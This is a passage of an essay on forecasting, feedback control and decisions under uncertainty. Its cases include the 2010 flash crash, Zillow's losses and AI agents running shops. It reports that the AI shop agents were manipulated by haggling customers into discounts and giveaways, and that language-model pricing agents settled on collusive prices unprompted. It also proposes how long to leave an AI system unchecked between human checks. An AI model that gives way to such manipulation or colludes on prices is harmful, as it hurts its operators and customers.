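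Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to settle if any one of their assumptions fails. The losses of neural networks generally lack the required curvature, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle for most modern AI systems. Even where the theorem applies, retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in practice people stop once the updates become small.

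The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. But drivers who have followed bad forecasts for a week may stop trusting the app. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review extensions that allow for delayed reactions and loss of trust.

### Accuracy through influence

A stable model isn't always the one with the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same arithmetic works for loans. In a hypothetical example, a bank lends to two equally large groups of borrowers, of whom 70% and 30% would default if its forecasts had no effect. The bank charges more interest to people it considers risky, which moves each group's default rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the distance between the forecast and 50%.

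The stable forecasts are 75% and 25%, and they match the actual default rates. Their Brier score (lower is better) is 0.188. The bank gets the lowest possible score, 0.183, by forecasting 83% and 17%. These forecasts are badly calibrated, because the actual default rates are then 77% and 23%. They still score better because they push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes each borrower's outcome less uncertain.

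Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning (predicting people as they are) from steering (changing people so they are easier to predict). A company that rewards an AI system only for accuracy rewards both learning and steering. No one could detect the problem from the bank's records without comparing them with what happened under different forecasts.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the price of the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes and then recovered. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), a report by the staffs of two US regulators, concluded that one large automated sale had set off the fall in an already fragile market.

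A fund used a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The sale took about 20 minutes. When the fund had made a sale of this size before, it had traded partly by hand and used programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

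High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves. Investigators called this a "hot-potato" effect (Mother Jones, 2010). It increased the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster, even though few people wanted to keep the contracts.

In a simplified model of this loop, let V be the trading volume unrelated to the fund, and suppose each contract the fund sells leads to m trades, including the fund's own sale. If the fund sells S contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09(V + mS) in the next. This is the route app's equation with b = 0.09m. Because b is positive, more selling in one minute leads to more selling in the next. If each contract changes hands five times, the fund ends up selling about 1.7 times as fast as it would if nobody resold. If each changes hands 12 times, b exceeds 1 and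 the fund's sales keep growing.

Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm the program sold about 35,000 contracts. In that time, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change and cancel orders (IFM 2011). Buyers then returned and the price rose.

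The market's condition, the program's effect on it and bad design all contributed to the crash. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes a market made nervous by economic news from Europe, where sellers already had trouble finding buyers. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders on the day of the crash that he intended to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to market manipulation. The program made these conditions worse by pushing the price down and raising trading volume, which made it sell faster. But its rule ignored price, a design error that anyone could have spotted without forecasting the market.

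According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program kept selling until 2:51, while the price was rising. So its sales alone can't explain the fall. The recovery began within seconds of the pause, which is fairly good evidence that the pause broke the loop, though the price might have been about to turn anyway. The pause came too late for other markets because traders had already carried the selling into them, and over the next few minutes some shares traded for as little as one cent.

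### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, used its pricing models to make offers on houses, which it then renovated and resold. In November 2021 it announced it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

Zillow made a large forecasting error. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter of 2021 for more than it later expected to sell them for (Zillow, 2021). That is about $31,000 for each house it bought in the quarter, or roughly 8% of a typical price. House prices had soared during the pandemic. Their growth slowed in the second half of 2021, but they didn't crash, so a modest change in the market was enough to cause a large loss.

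Zillow's offers also affected which houses it bought. Suppose three houses are each worth $400,000, and Zillow offers its model's valuations of $360,000, $400,000 and $440,000. These valuations are right on average. But if owners know what their houses are worth and refuse low offers, Zillow buys only the second and third houses and overpays by an average of $20,000. Testing the model on all houses would not reveal this, because the company's losses depend only on the houses it buys. Zillow's results don't show how much of its loss came from this selection.

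Zillow's purchases may also have raised local prices, which would have made its forecasts look right for as long as it kept buying. This effect can't have mattered much nationally, since Zillow bought well under 1% of the houses sold in the United States that quarter. It could have mattered in neighbourhoods where the company bought heavily.

Part of the trouble was mismanagement. According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the quarter and sold only 3,032. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that the company stopped signing new purchase contracts in October and blamed a renovation backlog and a lack of capacity. Slow renovation makes forecasting harder, because if the work takes three more months, the house's sale price must be forecast three months further ahead. Zillow was also slow to change course. Weeks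 after the October halt, it still expected to lose another $240–265 million, mostly on houses it had yet to take over.

Barton's explanation is therefore incomplete, and blaming a loss on unpredictability is more flattering than blaming it on poor management. But Zillow wasn't the only company to underestimate the risk. Its rival Opendoor stayed in the business and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when home prices fell in many of its markets.

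### Shops run by AI agents

The flash-crash program followed one fixed rule, and Zillow's models estimated one kind of number. An AI agent built on a language model can be put in charge of a whole business, including its prices, suppliers and staff. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests such agents, began with Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. Some early models ended with more money than a human player, who finished with $844, according to IntuitionLabs.

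In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of the language model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, and the mistakes described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* did not come from the difficulty of predicting a complex system. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

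For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, such as a list that always showed what each item had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Much of the early failure was therefore incompetence that better tools and procedures could fix. However, Anthropic changed many things at once, and it also helped that its staff had begun to tire of haggling.

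Anthropic's employees haggled with Claudius because they found that it gave discounts to people who pushed for them. As it became firmer on prices, some of them tried other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below market value. Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system, who persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Simulated customers that follow a fixed demand formula don't look for weaknesses in this way, so success in such a simulation may not carry over to real customers.

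In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a company credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 left. A month earlier, Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* had reported that the shop was down $62,000. The two figures can't both be right, and one publication may have confused the money left with the money lost.

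Luna caused some of the loss itself. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna never warned them. Some of the lateness may have been a reaction to Luna, if employees learned that it had no consequences, but one shop with no comparison can't show that. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, noted that more ruthless models had been more profitable in tests.

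Luna also faced costs that even a skilled human manager might not have overcome. Five months' rent came to $37,500, nearly twice what the shop took in, and the AI model cost about another $20,000.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes Andon Labs' newest trial, in which some of the strongest models available, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It spent $65 per business on advertising and sold nothing. A ranking by profit over three days rewards doing little, because a new business usually has to spend money before it earns any. The trial shows that these models couldn't make a quick profit under strict rules, which included a ban on contacting strangers. To find out whether the models were worse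 than people, Andon Labs would have to give people the same money, rules and time.

### Why reported cases mislead

We can't tell from these cases how often AI systems fail when they act in complex systems, because a crash is more likely to be reported than a program that has set prices sensibly for years. Suppose companies run 1,000 such systems and 20 of them fail badly. If journalists report on 80% of the failures and 1% of the successes, readers will hear about 16 failures and about 10 successes. They may conclude that most systems fail, even though 98% work.

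Other pressures make good news more likely to be reported. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported a success just two weeks after an Andon Labs agent took over a café in Stockholm, but curious visitors can fill a new café for that long whoever manages it. Zillow had to disclose its losses because it is a publicly traded company, whereas a private company with the same problem could have closed its programme quietly. However, Andon Labs's trials are harder than the jobs a cautious business would give AI agents, because the company sets out to find the agents' limits.

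Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines, six language models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. These totals are more informative than anecdotes, but sales figures don't show whether the machines made a profit, and the number of mistakes means little without the number of decisions. Cases like these are more useful for finding out how failures happen, because investigators can often follow the steps closely, but they can't establish a failure rate or show that AI does worse than the people it replaces.

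### When many agents act at once

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to stop it from being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them and tripled the number of refunds. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent noticed that US law bans onion futures. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots.

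A checker is less useful when it shares an agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of its decisions, and a checker overlooks 10% of mistakes. If the checker is equally likely to miss any mistake, 1% of decisions end up wrong. But if half of the agent's mistakes come from a blind spot that the checker shares, it misses all of those, and 5.5% of decisions end up wrong. A checker built on a different model may therefore catch more of the agent's mistakes than a second copy of the agent would, provided the two models didn't learn the same errors from the same data.

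Similar agents can also cause trouble that a test of one agent would not reveal. For example, five route apps might each serve a fifth of the drivers, with traffic equal to 80 − 0.3 times the sum of their forecasts. If an engineer retrains one app while the others stay fixed, its errors shrink by 70% at each update. But if all five start at 40 and retrain every night on the same traffic data, their forecasts stay identical, the total response is b = −1.5, and the forecasts diverge exactly as the single app's did in the earlier example. If the apps take turns retraining, the forecasts settle at 32. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite proofs that several competing learners can settle even when they retrain at the same time, but these proofs also require the response to be weak enough.

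Correlated errors become more likely as more companies build on the same few models. In its first report on the shop, Anthropic warned of cascading effects if many agents based on similar models go wrong for similar reasons. The flash crash suggests what that could look like. The high-frequency programs followed similar strategies, and they could all buy and resell contracts within seconds but couldn't all hold on to them as prices fell. Nobody has yet documented a comparable failure among language-model agents in a real market, so the comparison is tentative.

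Agents that each do their job well may also interact in ways that benefit their owners but harm others. In simulated markets, pricing agents built on language models have arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

### Prediction and cooperation

One response is to build AI systems that predict how other agents will react. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, June 2026) argues that predicting other agents can't replace cooperating with them. According to the paper, developers train and test AI systems as if the world would stay the same after deployment. But people, institutions and other programs adapt, and the harder a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster they change the behaviour behind those patterns.

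They give three reasons why better prediction wouldn't solve this:

1. A powerful new system creates situations that have never existed, so past data can't show how people will respond to it.
2. People who know that a system predicts them may change their behaviour because of the prediction.
3. The possible combinations of beliefs, goals and strategies among many agents are too numerous to model.

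They add that even perfect prediction wouldn't be enough, because people in an open society expect to be able to contest decisions that affect them. A system that imposes an outcome because it has predicted everyone's reactions denies them that chance.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. Trivedi and colleagues cite Perdomo and colleagues in support, but that paper's theorem on retraining shows that a forecaster can sometimes account for people's reactions without negotiating with anyone. The theorem does not hold when reactions are strong. Trivedi and colleagues also accept that the problem may be small for weak systems. The third reason applies to predicting every agent in detail, but a route app needs only the total number of cars, which is often much easier to forecast.

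All three reasons also create difficulties for a cooperating agent, which has to judge whether its partners will keep an agreement and how outsiders will respond. Cooperation can reduce those difficulties, because partners can say what they intend and a binding agreement limits what they may do. This may be the best form of the argument, but it makes cooperation a way to improve prediction as much as an alternative to it.

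The definition of cooperation is another weak point. Trivedi and colleagues use the word for the process by which a society selects beneficial arrangements and avoids harmful ones, so their claim that lasting good outcomes require cooperation is nearly true by definition. In the everyday sense, pricing agents that keep prices high are cooperating with one another at their customers' expense. The point about contesting decisions is a reason to object to rule by prediction, whether or not the predictions are accurate. It doesn't bear on whether a system would work unless people can resist decisions they reject.

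Trivedi and colleagues also argue that even a single well-designed system has to operate among people and institutions that adapt to it, in reply to critics who think one such system would be easier to oversee than many interacting ones. Their reply is convincing, and the office shop illustrates it. The shop had only one Claudius, and customers still learned how to exploit it.

They propose testing AI systems against opponents that adapt. For example, Vending-Bench would be a stricter test if its customers learned to haggle. Such tests are hard to design because the score depends on how quickly the opponents learn and how far ahead they reason, and Trivedi and colleagues find that no existing method meets all their requirements. A shopkeeping agent that holds its prices against one set of simulated hagglers might still give products away to another.

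## Steering a system that cannot be predicted far ahead

Feedback control means repeatedly measuring a system and correcting it instead of following a fixed plan. For example, a shopkeeper who checks the accounts every evening can correct a bad price the next morning without having predicted what any customer would do. Feedback control can keep even a chaotic system near a chosen state, although nobody could forecast that system for long without the corrections.

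### Holding a chaotic system in place

A chaotic system keeps passing close to states where it would stay, and cycles it would repeat, if nothing disturbed it. It never settles into them because any small deviation grows. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed how to hold a system at such a state or cycle with small adjustments.

Take the map x → r·x(1−x) with r = 3.9, which is chaotic. Its resting point is 1 − 1/r, or about 0.744, and a value exactly there would stay there. Call a small deviation from the resting point u, and suppose a controller can change r by a small amount v before each step. One step later the deviation is about

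−1.9u + 0.19v

Without a correction, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.9 and changes sign at every step. The two terms cancel if v is about ten times u. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) gives the same correction as a general formula.

For example, suppose the value is 0.749. With r at 3.9, the next value would be 0.733, about twice as far from the resting point of 0.744. Raising r to 3.954 for that one step makes the next value 0.7433 instead, which removes about 95% of the deviation. The controller then measures the remaining deviation and corrects again. It forecasts only one step ahead, but the value stays near 0.744 as long as the corrections continue.

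If r can change by at most 0.05, the controller can cancel only deviations of up to 0.005. It has to wait until the map happens to land that close to the target, which takes roughly 200 steps on average. Halving the permitted change roughly doubles the wait. Ott and colleagues found that random noise can knock the system out of range, after which the wait begins again. Small adjustments also cannot hold the map at every value. Holding it at 0.6 would require r = 2.5, which is far outside the permitted range.

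The operator doesn't need the system's equations, because past measurements show where the resting point is and how fast deviations from it grow. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method to hold a chaotic physical system on a chosen cycle and switch between cycles at will. In *Controlling a Chaotic System* (1991), Singer, Wang and Bau used weak feedback signals to calm chaotic flow in a loop of heated fluid, where the flow resembles the one Lorenz modelled.

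Delay makes control harder. If each measurement takes two steps to reach the controller, the deviation grows 3.6-fold (1.9 × 1.9) before the correction acts. The change in r must then be 36 times the measured deviation instead of ten times. With the same limit on r, the controller can correct measured deviations only up to 0.0014. Any measurement error also grows 3.6-fold before the correction acts.

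### The least information a controller needs

Suppose the controller knows only that the deviation lies within some interval. One step later, that interval is 1.9 times as wide. If the controller then receives one bit identifying which half contains the deviation, the width falls to 0.95 times its original value, so the uncertainty slowly shrinks. If the controller gets one bit only every second step, the interval becomes about 1.8 times as wide every two steps and control fails.

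The general rule, known as the data-rate theorem, is that a controller can stabilise a system only if it receives information at least as fast as the instability creates uncertainty. If deviations grow by a factor a at each step, the minimum is log₂ a bits per step, which is about 0.93 for the map. A controller can barely hold the map in place if it receives one bit on 93 steps out of 100, and can't if it receives one on only 92. If a system is unstable in several directions, the total minimum is the sum of the minimums for each direction.

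*Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, by Nair, Evans and colleagues, proved the theorem for nonlinear systems near a chosen resting point and gave a scheme that works at any data rate above the minimum. Better AI can't lower this minimum, although a better controller may waste less of the information it receives. The minimum depends on how fast deviations grow near the resting point, so an operator can reduce it by choosing a less unstable one. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), keeping a nonlinear system within a wider region, or bringing it back from anywhere, is a different problem.

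The proof assumes that there is no noise and that every message arrives. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) drops both assumptions for linear systems. The controller's error keeps growing while no message arrives, so a run of lost messages can undo a long period of good control. If deviations grow 1.9-fold per step and messages are lost at random, the average squared deviation stays bounded only if fewer than 28% of messages are lost. Above that rate, putting more information into each message can't keep it bounded.

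Links can also deliver wrong messages. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* considers links on which no code can rule out such errors entirely. The chance of a large deviation can then fall no faster than some power of its size. For example, doubling the size might make a deviation only eight times rarer. An operator therefore can't ignore very large deviations, even though they are uncommon.

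### Planning a short way ahead

In most real systems the effects of an action take a while to appear, so a controller has to look further than one step. A common method is model predictive control:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use a model to simulate several sequences of actions over a short period.
3. Carry out only the first action of the best sequence.
4. Discard the rest of the plan, measure again and repeat.

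The simplest version of the controller looks one step ahead. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) includes such a controller as a benchmark on simulated power grids. At each step, this controller simulates the next step for every candidate action and picks the best action.

The period should be short because errors compound when a model runs on its own output. Suppose a learned model of the map is wrong by 0.001 at each step, and each of these errors then grows 1.9-fold per step. After n steps the total error can reach

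0.001 × (1.9ⁿ − 1)/0.9

The forecast error is 0.001 after one step, 0.026 after five and 0.68 after ten, by which time the forecast is useless. Measuring the system after every step keeps the error from building up.

A learned model's errors can also carry a simulation into states unlike any in the training data, where the model is probably even less accurate. Searching for the best plan then adds another problem, because it favours plans that the model overrates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model misjudges each by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of s. On average, the plan that looks best will seem about 2.5s better than it is. This overestimate is larger for longer plans because s grows with the length of the simulation. Zillow had a similar problem when homeowners accepted the offers that were too high.

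A planning period can also be too short. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) simulated a grid whose controller worked from estimates of demand. Better estimates helped it run the grid, but it occasionally did better with estimates than with the true figures. It reacted to present demand without planning how to use storage, and a battery drained at noon can't supply power in the evening. The planning period has to be long enough to include such effects but short enough for the model to remain accurate, and in some systems no period meets both conditions.

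### Trials on real machines

Many recent controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually favours those that earn more. In 2020 Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported using it to steer stratospheric balloons for the company Loon. Such a balloon can only rise or sink, so it must find a height where the wind blows the right way. It can measure the wind where it is but has only uncertain forecasts for other heights. The controller learned in simulated winds and made a new decision every few minutes. In a 39-day trial over the Pacific, it was better than Loon's earlier algorithm at keeping balloons within 50 kilometres of their station.

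Degrave, Felici and colleagues applied the same approach to nuclear fusion in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). They trained a controller in a simulator, then ran it on a real tokamak in Switzerland, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The controller held the plasma in several different shapes and once kept two separate plasmas in the vessel. It worked from 90 observations of the plasma, according to Axios' *This AI can control the fuel for fusion energy* (2022).

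A trial from August 2026 on the Chinese tokamak EXL-50U shows how a learned controller compares with an ordinary one. Any vertical movement of the plasma in this machine grows exponentially unless a controller opposes it. The plasma collapsed in 38% of 251 recent runs, and vertical movement caused 77% of those collapses. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) let a learned controller take over in more than ten runs, and it kept the plasma stable for as long as it was in use. In seven runs that they chose as representative, its average error was typically 1–5 millimetres. The machine's usual controller, a simple formula that uses the current error and its recent history, held the plasma in place about as accurately but worked the control coil harder.

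Turbulence is a harder test because it is chaotic on many scales. In *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025) put a 60-centimetre model of a car body in a wind tunnel. The air behind such a body flips irregularly between left and right, which adds drag. A controller read 64 pressure sensors and moved two flaps 100 times a second. It learned directly in the tunnel over 300 runs of 40 seconds each.

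The controller cut drag by 3.64%. In an earlier study, three controllers that engineers had designed from models cut it by 0.9–2.0%. Moving the flaps used about 16% of the power saved. A version trained only at wind speeds of 15 and 17 metres per second also reduced drag at speeds from 6 to 36 metres per second.

To test whether feedback mattered, Zhang and colleagues recorded the flap movements from a successful run and replayed them from a different starting moment. The benefit disappeared, so the movements had worked only as responses to that particular flow. The controller didn't need a long forecast of the turbulence because the main swirls form six to eight times a second and it could measure and respond at least 12 times during each one. But fitting the flaps and holding them still had already reduced drag by 6.7%, more than the controller added, which shows that redesigning a system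 can sometimes do more than controlling it.

Feedback doesn't always improve control much. Avdiiv, Weiner and Steinfurth (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Separation Control in Turbulent Wind-Tunnel Flow*, used puffs of compressed air to keep a turbulent flow attached to a sloping wall. With their learned controller, the air at its one sensor flowed forwards about 53% of the time. Valves that opened in a fixed rhythm, with no sensor, achieved about 51% once engineers had optimised the rhythm. They also did better upstream. Avdiiv and colleagues think the effect further downstream depends mainly on the average amount of momentum the puffs add, in which case their exact timing matters little.

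Their trial also supports judging actions over a short period. One version of the controller credited each decision with the rewards from the next 24 milliseconds, roughly the time the flow takes to respond. It settled on a good strategy after about 20 episodes, or two minutes of flow. Another version credited each decision with the rewards from the rest of a six-second episode and was still fluctuating after 500 episodes.

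Results from simulations can look much better. In *Policy-DRIFT*, Mahajan, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut drag by 49% in a simulated channel. This figure isn't directly comparable with the wind-tunnel results because they were reducing friction along a wall rather than the drag behind a car. A simulation can also leave out problems caused by real sensors and moving parts.

Learned controllers for power grids are still tested mostly in simulation. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) found that plain learned controllers failed under stress, while controllers designed only for safety were too cautious. In Malik's design, a learned program proposes an action, and a separate program simulates its short-term effects and blocks it if the result is unsafe. This protects only against dangers that the simulation includes. If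 the simulation left out voltage, for example, the program might have allowed the steps that Iberian operators took before the 2025 blackout.

### When correction can replace prediction

A short calculation shows what these successes required. Suppose a measurement is off by m, errors grow at the rate λ, and the controller can correct a deviation of at most c. Let τ be the time between measurements and d the delay before a correction takes effect. By the time a correction based on the next measurement acts, the original error has grown to m e^(λ(τ+d)). That must still be less than c, so

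τ + d < (1/λ) ln(c/m)

This is the formula for the forecast horizon, with the largest correctable deviation as the tolerance. The horizon therefore has to cover only the time between measurements plus the delay, no matter how long the task lasts. For the map, with m = 0.0001 and c = 0.005, the limit is about six steps. Noise and model error shorten it.

Each condition for success follows from this inequality. Fast measurement keeps τ small, and quick action keeps d small. The controller also needs enough influence over the system, because more influence makes c larger. Measurements must reveal deviations reliably as well as be precise, since a gauge that masks deviations makes m far larger than the operator believes. Errors must also be recoverable, because c can't exceed the distance to any point of no return.

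Delayed corrections can make errors grow even when they wouldn't grow by themselves. A hypothetical central bank measures the gap between inflation and its target every quarter and acts to remove a fixed share of it, but each action takes effect a year later. If the share is more than about 44%, the bank keeps correcting gaps that its earlier decisions have already closed, and inflation swings ever more widely. If the effect takes two years, the limit falls to about 21%. Slow feedback therefore requires small corrections, which may be too weak for a fast-moving problem.

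### Fisheries, economies and the climate

Annual measurements of the Newfoundland cod stock were frequent enough, since the stock changes over years, but the fishery failed the other conditions. The trawlers' catch rates were a misleading measure of the stock. Young cod take several years to grow and spawn, so a lower quota could rebuild the stock only slowly. The minister could have cut fishing sharply but held back, and the damage was very slow to reverse.

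Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026) write in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* that feedback in organisations and social systems "often arrives late, distorted, or endogenous". Endogenous feedback is partly a product of the decision itself. All three problems affect economic policy. Interest rate changes can take a year or more to have their full effect, statistical offices revise growth figures after publishing them, and people change their behaviour when they expect a new policy.

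*Exogenous Versus Endogenous for Chaotic Business Cycles* (2015) uses Ott and colleagues' method to stabilize a mathematical model of business cycles. The method requires measuring the model's state exactly and fine-tuning one of its parameters at every step, which no central bank can do in a real economy. Some narrower parts of an economy come closer to meeting these conditions. For example, an exchange's computers can register orders at once and pause trading immediately, as they did in the flash crash.

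Measurement is the easiest part of steering the climate, because many independent groups track temperature and carbon dioxide. Influence is harder, because nearly 200 governments share control of emissions. Much of the warming from carbon dioxide lasts for centuries after the gas is emitted, and crossing a tipping point might be irreversible on any timescale that matters to people. Governments can still use feedback to adjust their policies every few years, but if they wait for the Atlantic circulation to collapse before cutting emissions, they will be too late. Irreversible decisions therefore require some foresight, even if it is uncertain.

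### How long to leave an AI system unchecked

The same reasoning applies to people who supervise an AI system, with their checks serving as the measurements and their interventions as the corrections. The system should therefore act alone for less time than its tested horizon, the longest period over which tests have shown that its errors stay acceptably rare and correctable. A check is useful only if someone can still change the outcome. In the flash crash, a review every half hour would have come too late.

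An operator can measure the horizon as follows:

1. Define failure as the point after which a check could no longer put things right at an acceptable cost. For a shopkeeping agent, this might be signing a lease or paying a fraudulent supplier.
2. Run the AI system many times from varied starting conditions, including rare and hostile ones, for longer than anyone plans to leave it alone. Record when each run first fails.
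3. Work out the share of runs that have failed by each point in time. The tested horizon is the longest time for which that share is acceptably low, with an allowance for luck. If none of n runs fails, the true failure rate could still be about 3/n, so it takes about 300 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.
4. Subtract the time people need to notice a problem, decide what to do and act. What remains is the longest acceptable interval between checks.
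5. Repeat the test for each set of conditions, and again whenever the AI system or its surroundings change.

In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) report results that show why the conditions need separate tests. They ran a learned controller on 1,024 scenarios in a simulated tokamak. The controller had to move the plasma off the vessel wall and hold it in the new shape until the end of a 1.2-second run.

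| Target current (kiloamperes) | Reached the new shape | Held it 0.1 s | Held it 0.5 s | Held it to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 | 100% | 98% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 | 98% | 95% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 | 59% | 38% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 86% | 77% | 67% | 58% |

The overall figures do not show how much the results differ between low and high currents. An operator who could accept failure in 5% of runs would have an acceptable horizon of somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds at the lowest currents, but none at the highest. Adishchev and colleagues believe, however, that no controller could reach some of the high-current targets without extra heating.

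Their simulation also illustrates why frequent checks may not be enough. The magnetic coils respond within milliseconds, but the plasma's density takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds to respond to the fuel valve. A check a few milliseconds after a fuelling mistake would find nothing wrong. Supervisors of slow systems therefore have to examine the AI system's decisions as well as the results so far.

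Tests can overstate the horizon if real conditions are harsher than the test or if people learn to exploit the AI system, as customers did in Anthropic's office shop. It is safer to start with intervals between checks that are well below the tested horizon, then lengthen them as the system builds a record in real use. If even the shortest practical interval is too long, the operator can limit what the AI system may do between checks. An agent that can spend at most $100 before the next check, and can't sign contracts, has less opportunity to make a mistake that its supervisor can't repair.

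## Choosing actions when the models disagree

When a fisheries manager's mistakes take years to show up, frequent correction is of little use, because the stock may have collapsed by then, as Newfoundland's cod did. The manager has to choose well the first time, often with several models that fit past data about equally well but make different predictions.

A hypothetical fishery has three models of its fish stock. The table shows the ten-year payoff from each quota under each model, in millions of dollars.

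| Quota | Collapse-prone stock | Middling stock | Resilient stock | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | −100 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Medium | 20 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Low | 30 | 35 | 40 | 50 |

Regret is the difference between what an action earns and what the best action would have earned in the same conditions. If the stock is prone to collapse, the high quota loses 100 and the low quota, which is the best choice, earns 30, so the high quota's regret is 130. A manager who wants to minimize the largest possible regret picks the medium quota, while one who compares only the worst-case earnings picks the low quota, which always earns at least 30.

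The usual alternative is to maximise expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. Suppose only the two extreme stocks are possible, and the chance of the collapse-prone one is p. The high quota is then worth 90 − 190p on average and the medium quota 60 − 40p, so the high quota is better only if p is below 0.2. A manager who raises the estimate of p from 15% to 25% should therefore switch from the high quota to the medium one. The manager can't get p from the three models, because each assumes one kind of stock.

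### Why the best-looking action disappoints

If the manager avoids the disagreement by trusting one model and taking the action with the highest predicted value, they will tend to pick actions whose value the model overstates, as with long simulated plans. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average.

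Untried actions make this worse because models usually predict them less accurately. Suppose a familiar action is known to be worth 0.5, and nine untried ones are worth zero but their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of one. At least one of the nine will look better than the familiar action about 96% of the time.

Some governments use a program to place refugees in cities where a model predicts they will find work. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulated such a system in which no placement rule could beat random assignment. The standard evaluation method still showed a gain in employment of about 60%. Published estimates of the gain from real systems ranged from 22% to 75%.

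One way to evaluate a new placement rule is to use a model to predict what would have happened under its placements. Of 55 *Management Science* papers on data-driven decisions, 53 relied on this method. Training separate models to choose and evaluate placements doesn't make it reliable, because both may have the same bias where data are scarce. A safer method requires records of random assignment, and scores the new rule only on people who happened to receive the placement it would have chosen. The developers of one refugee placement system have since supported their claims with estimates that don't depend on such a model, so the gains they reported may be real.

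A blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), notes that hierarchical Bayesian analysis addresses the original problem. This method pulls each estimate towards the average for similar options, and pulls the more uncertain ones further. The method helps when the analyst knows roughly how large the errors are, but it can't remove a bias that nobody has noticed.

### Testing plans against many futures

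Robust decision making replaces the search for the best plan with a search for one that does acceptably well under many assumptions. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in 2003. In outline, following Lempert (2015) and Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert*, it works like this:

1. List several plans, the goals they should meet and a wide range of plausible futures, without deciding which future is most likely.
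2. Simulate every plan in every future.
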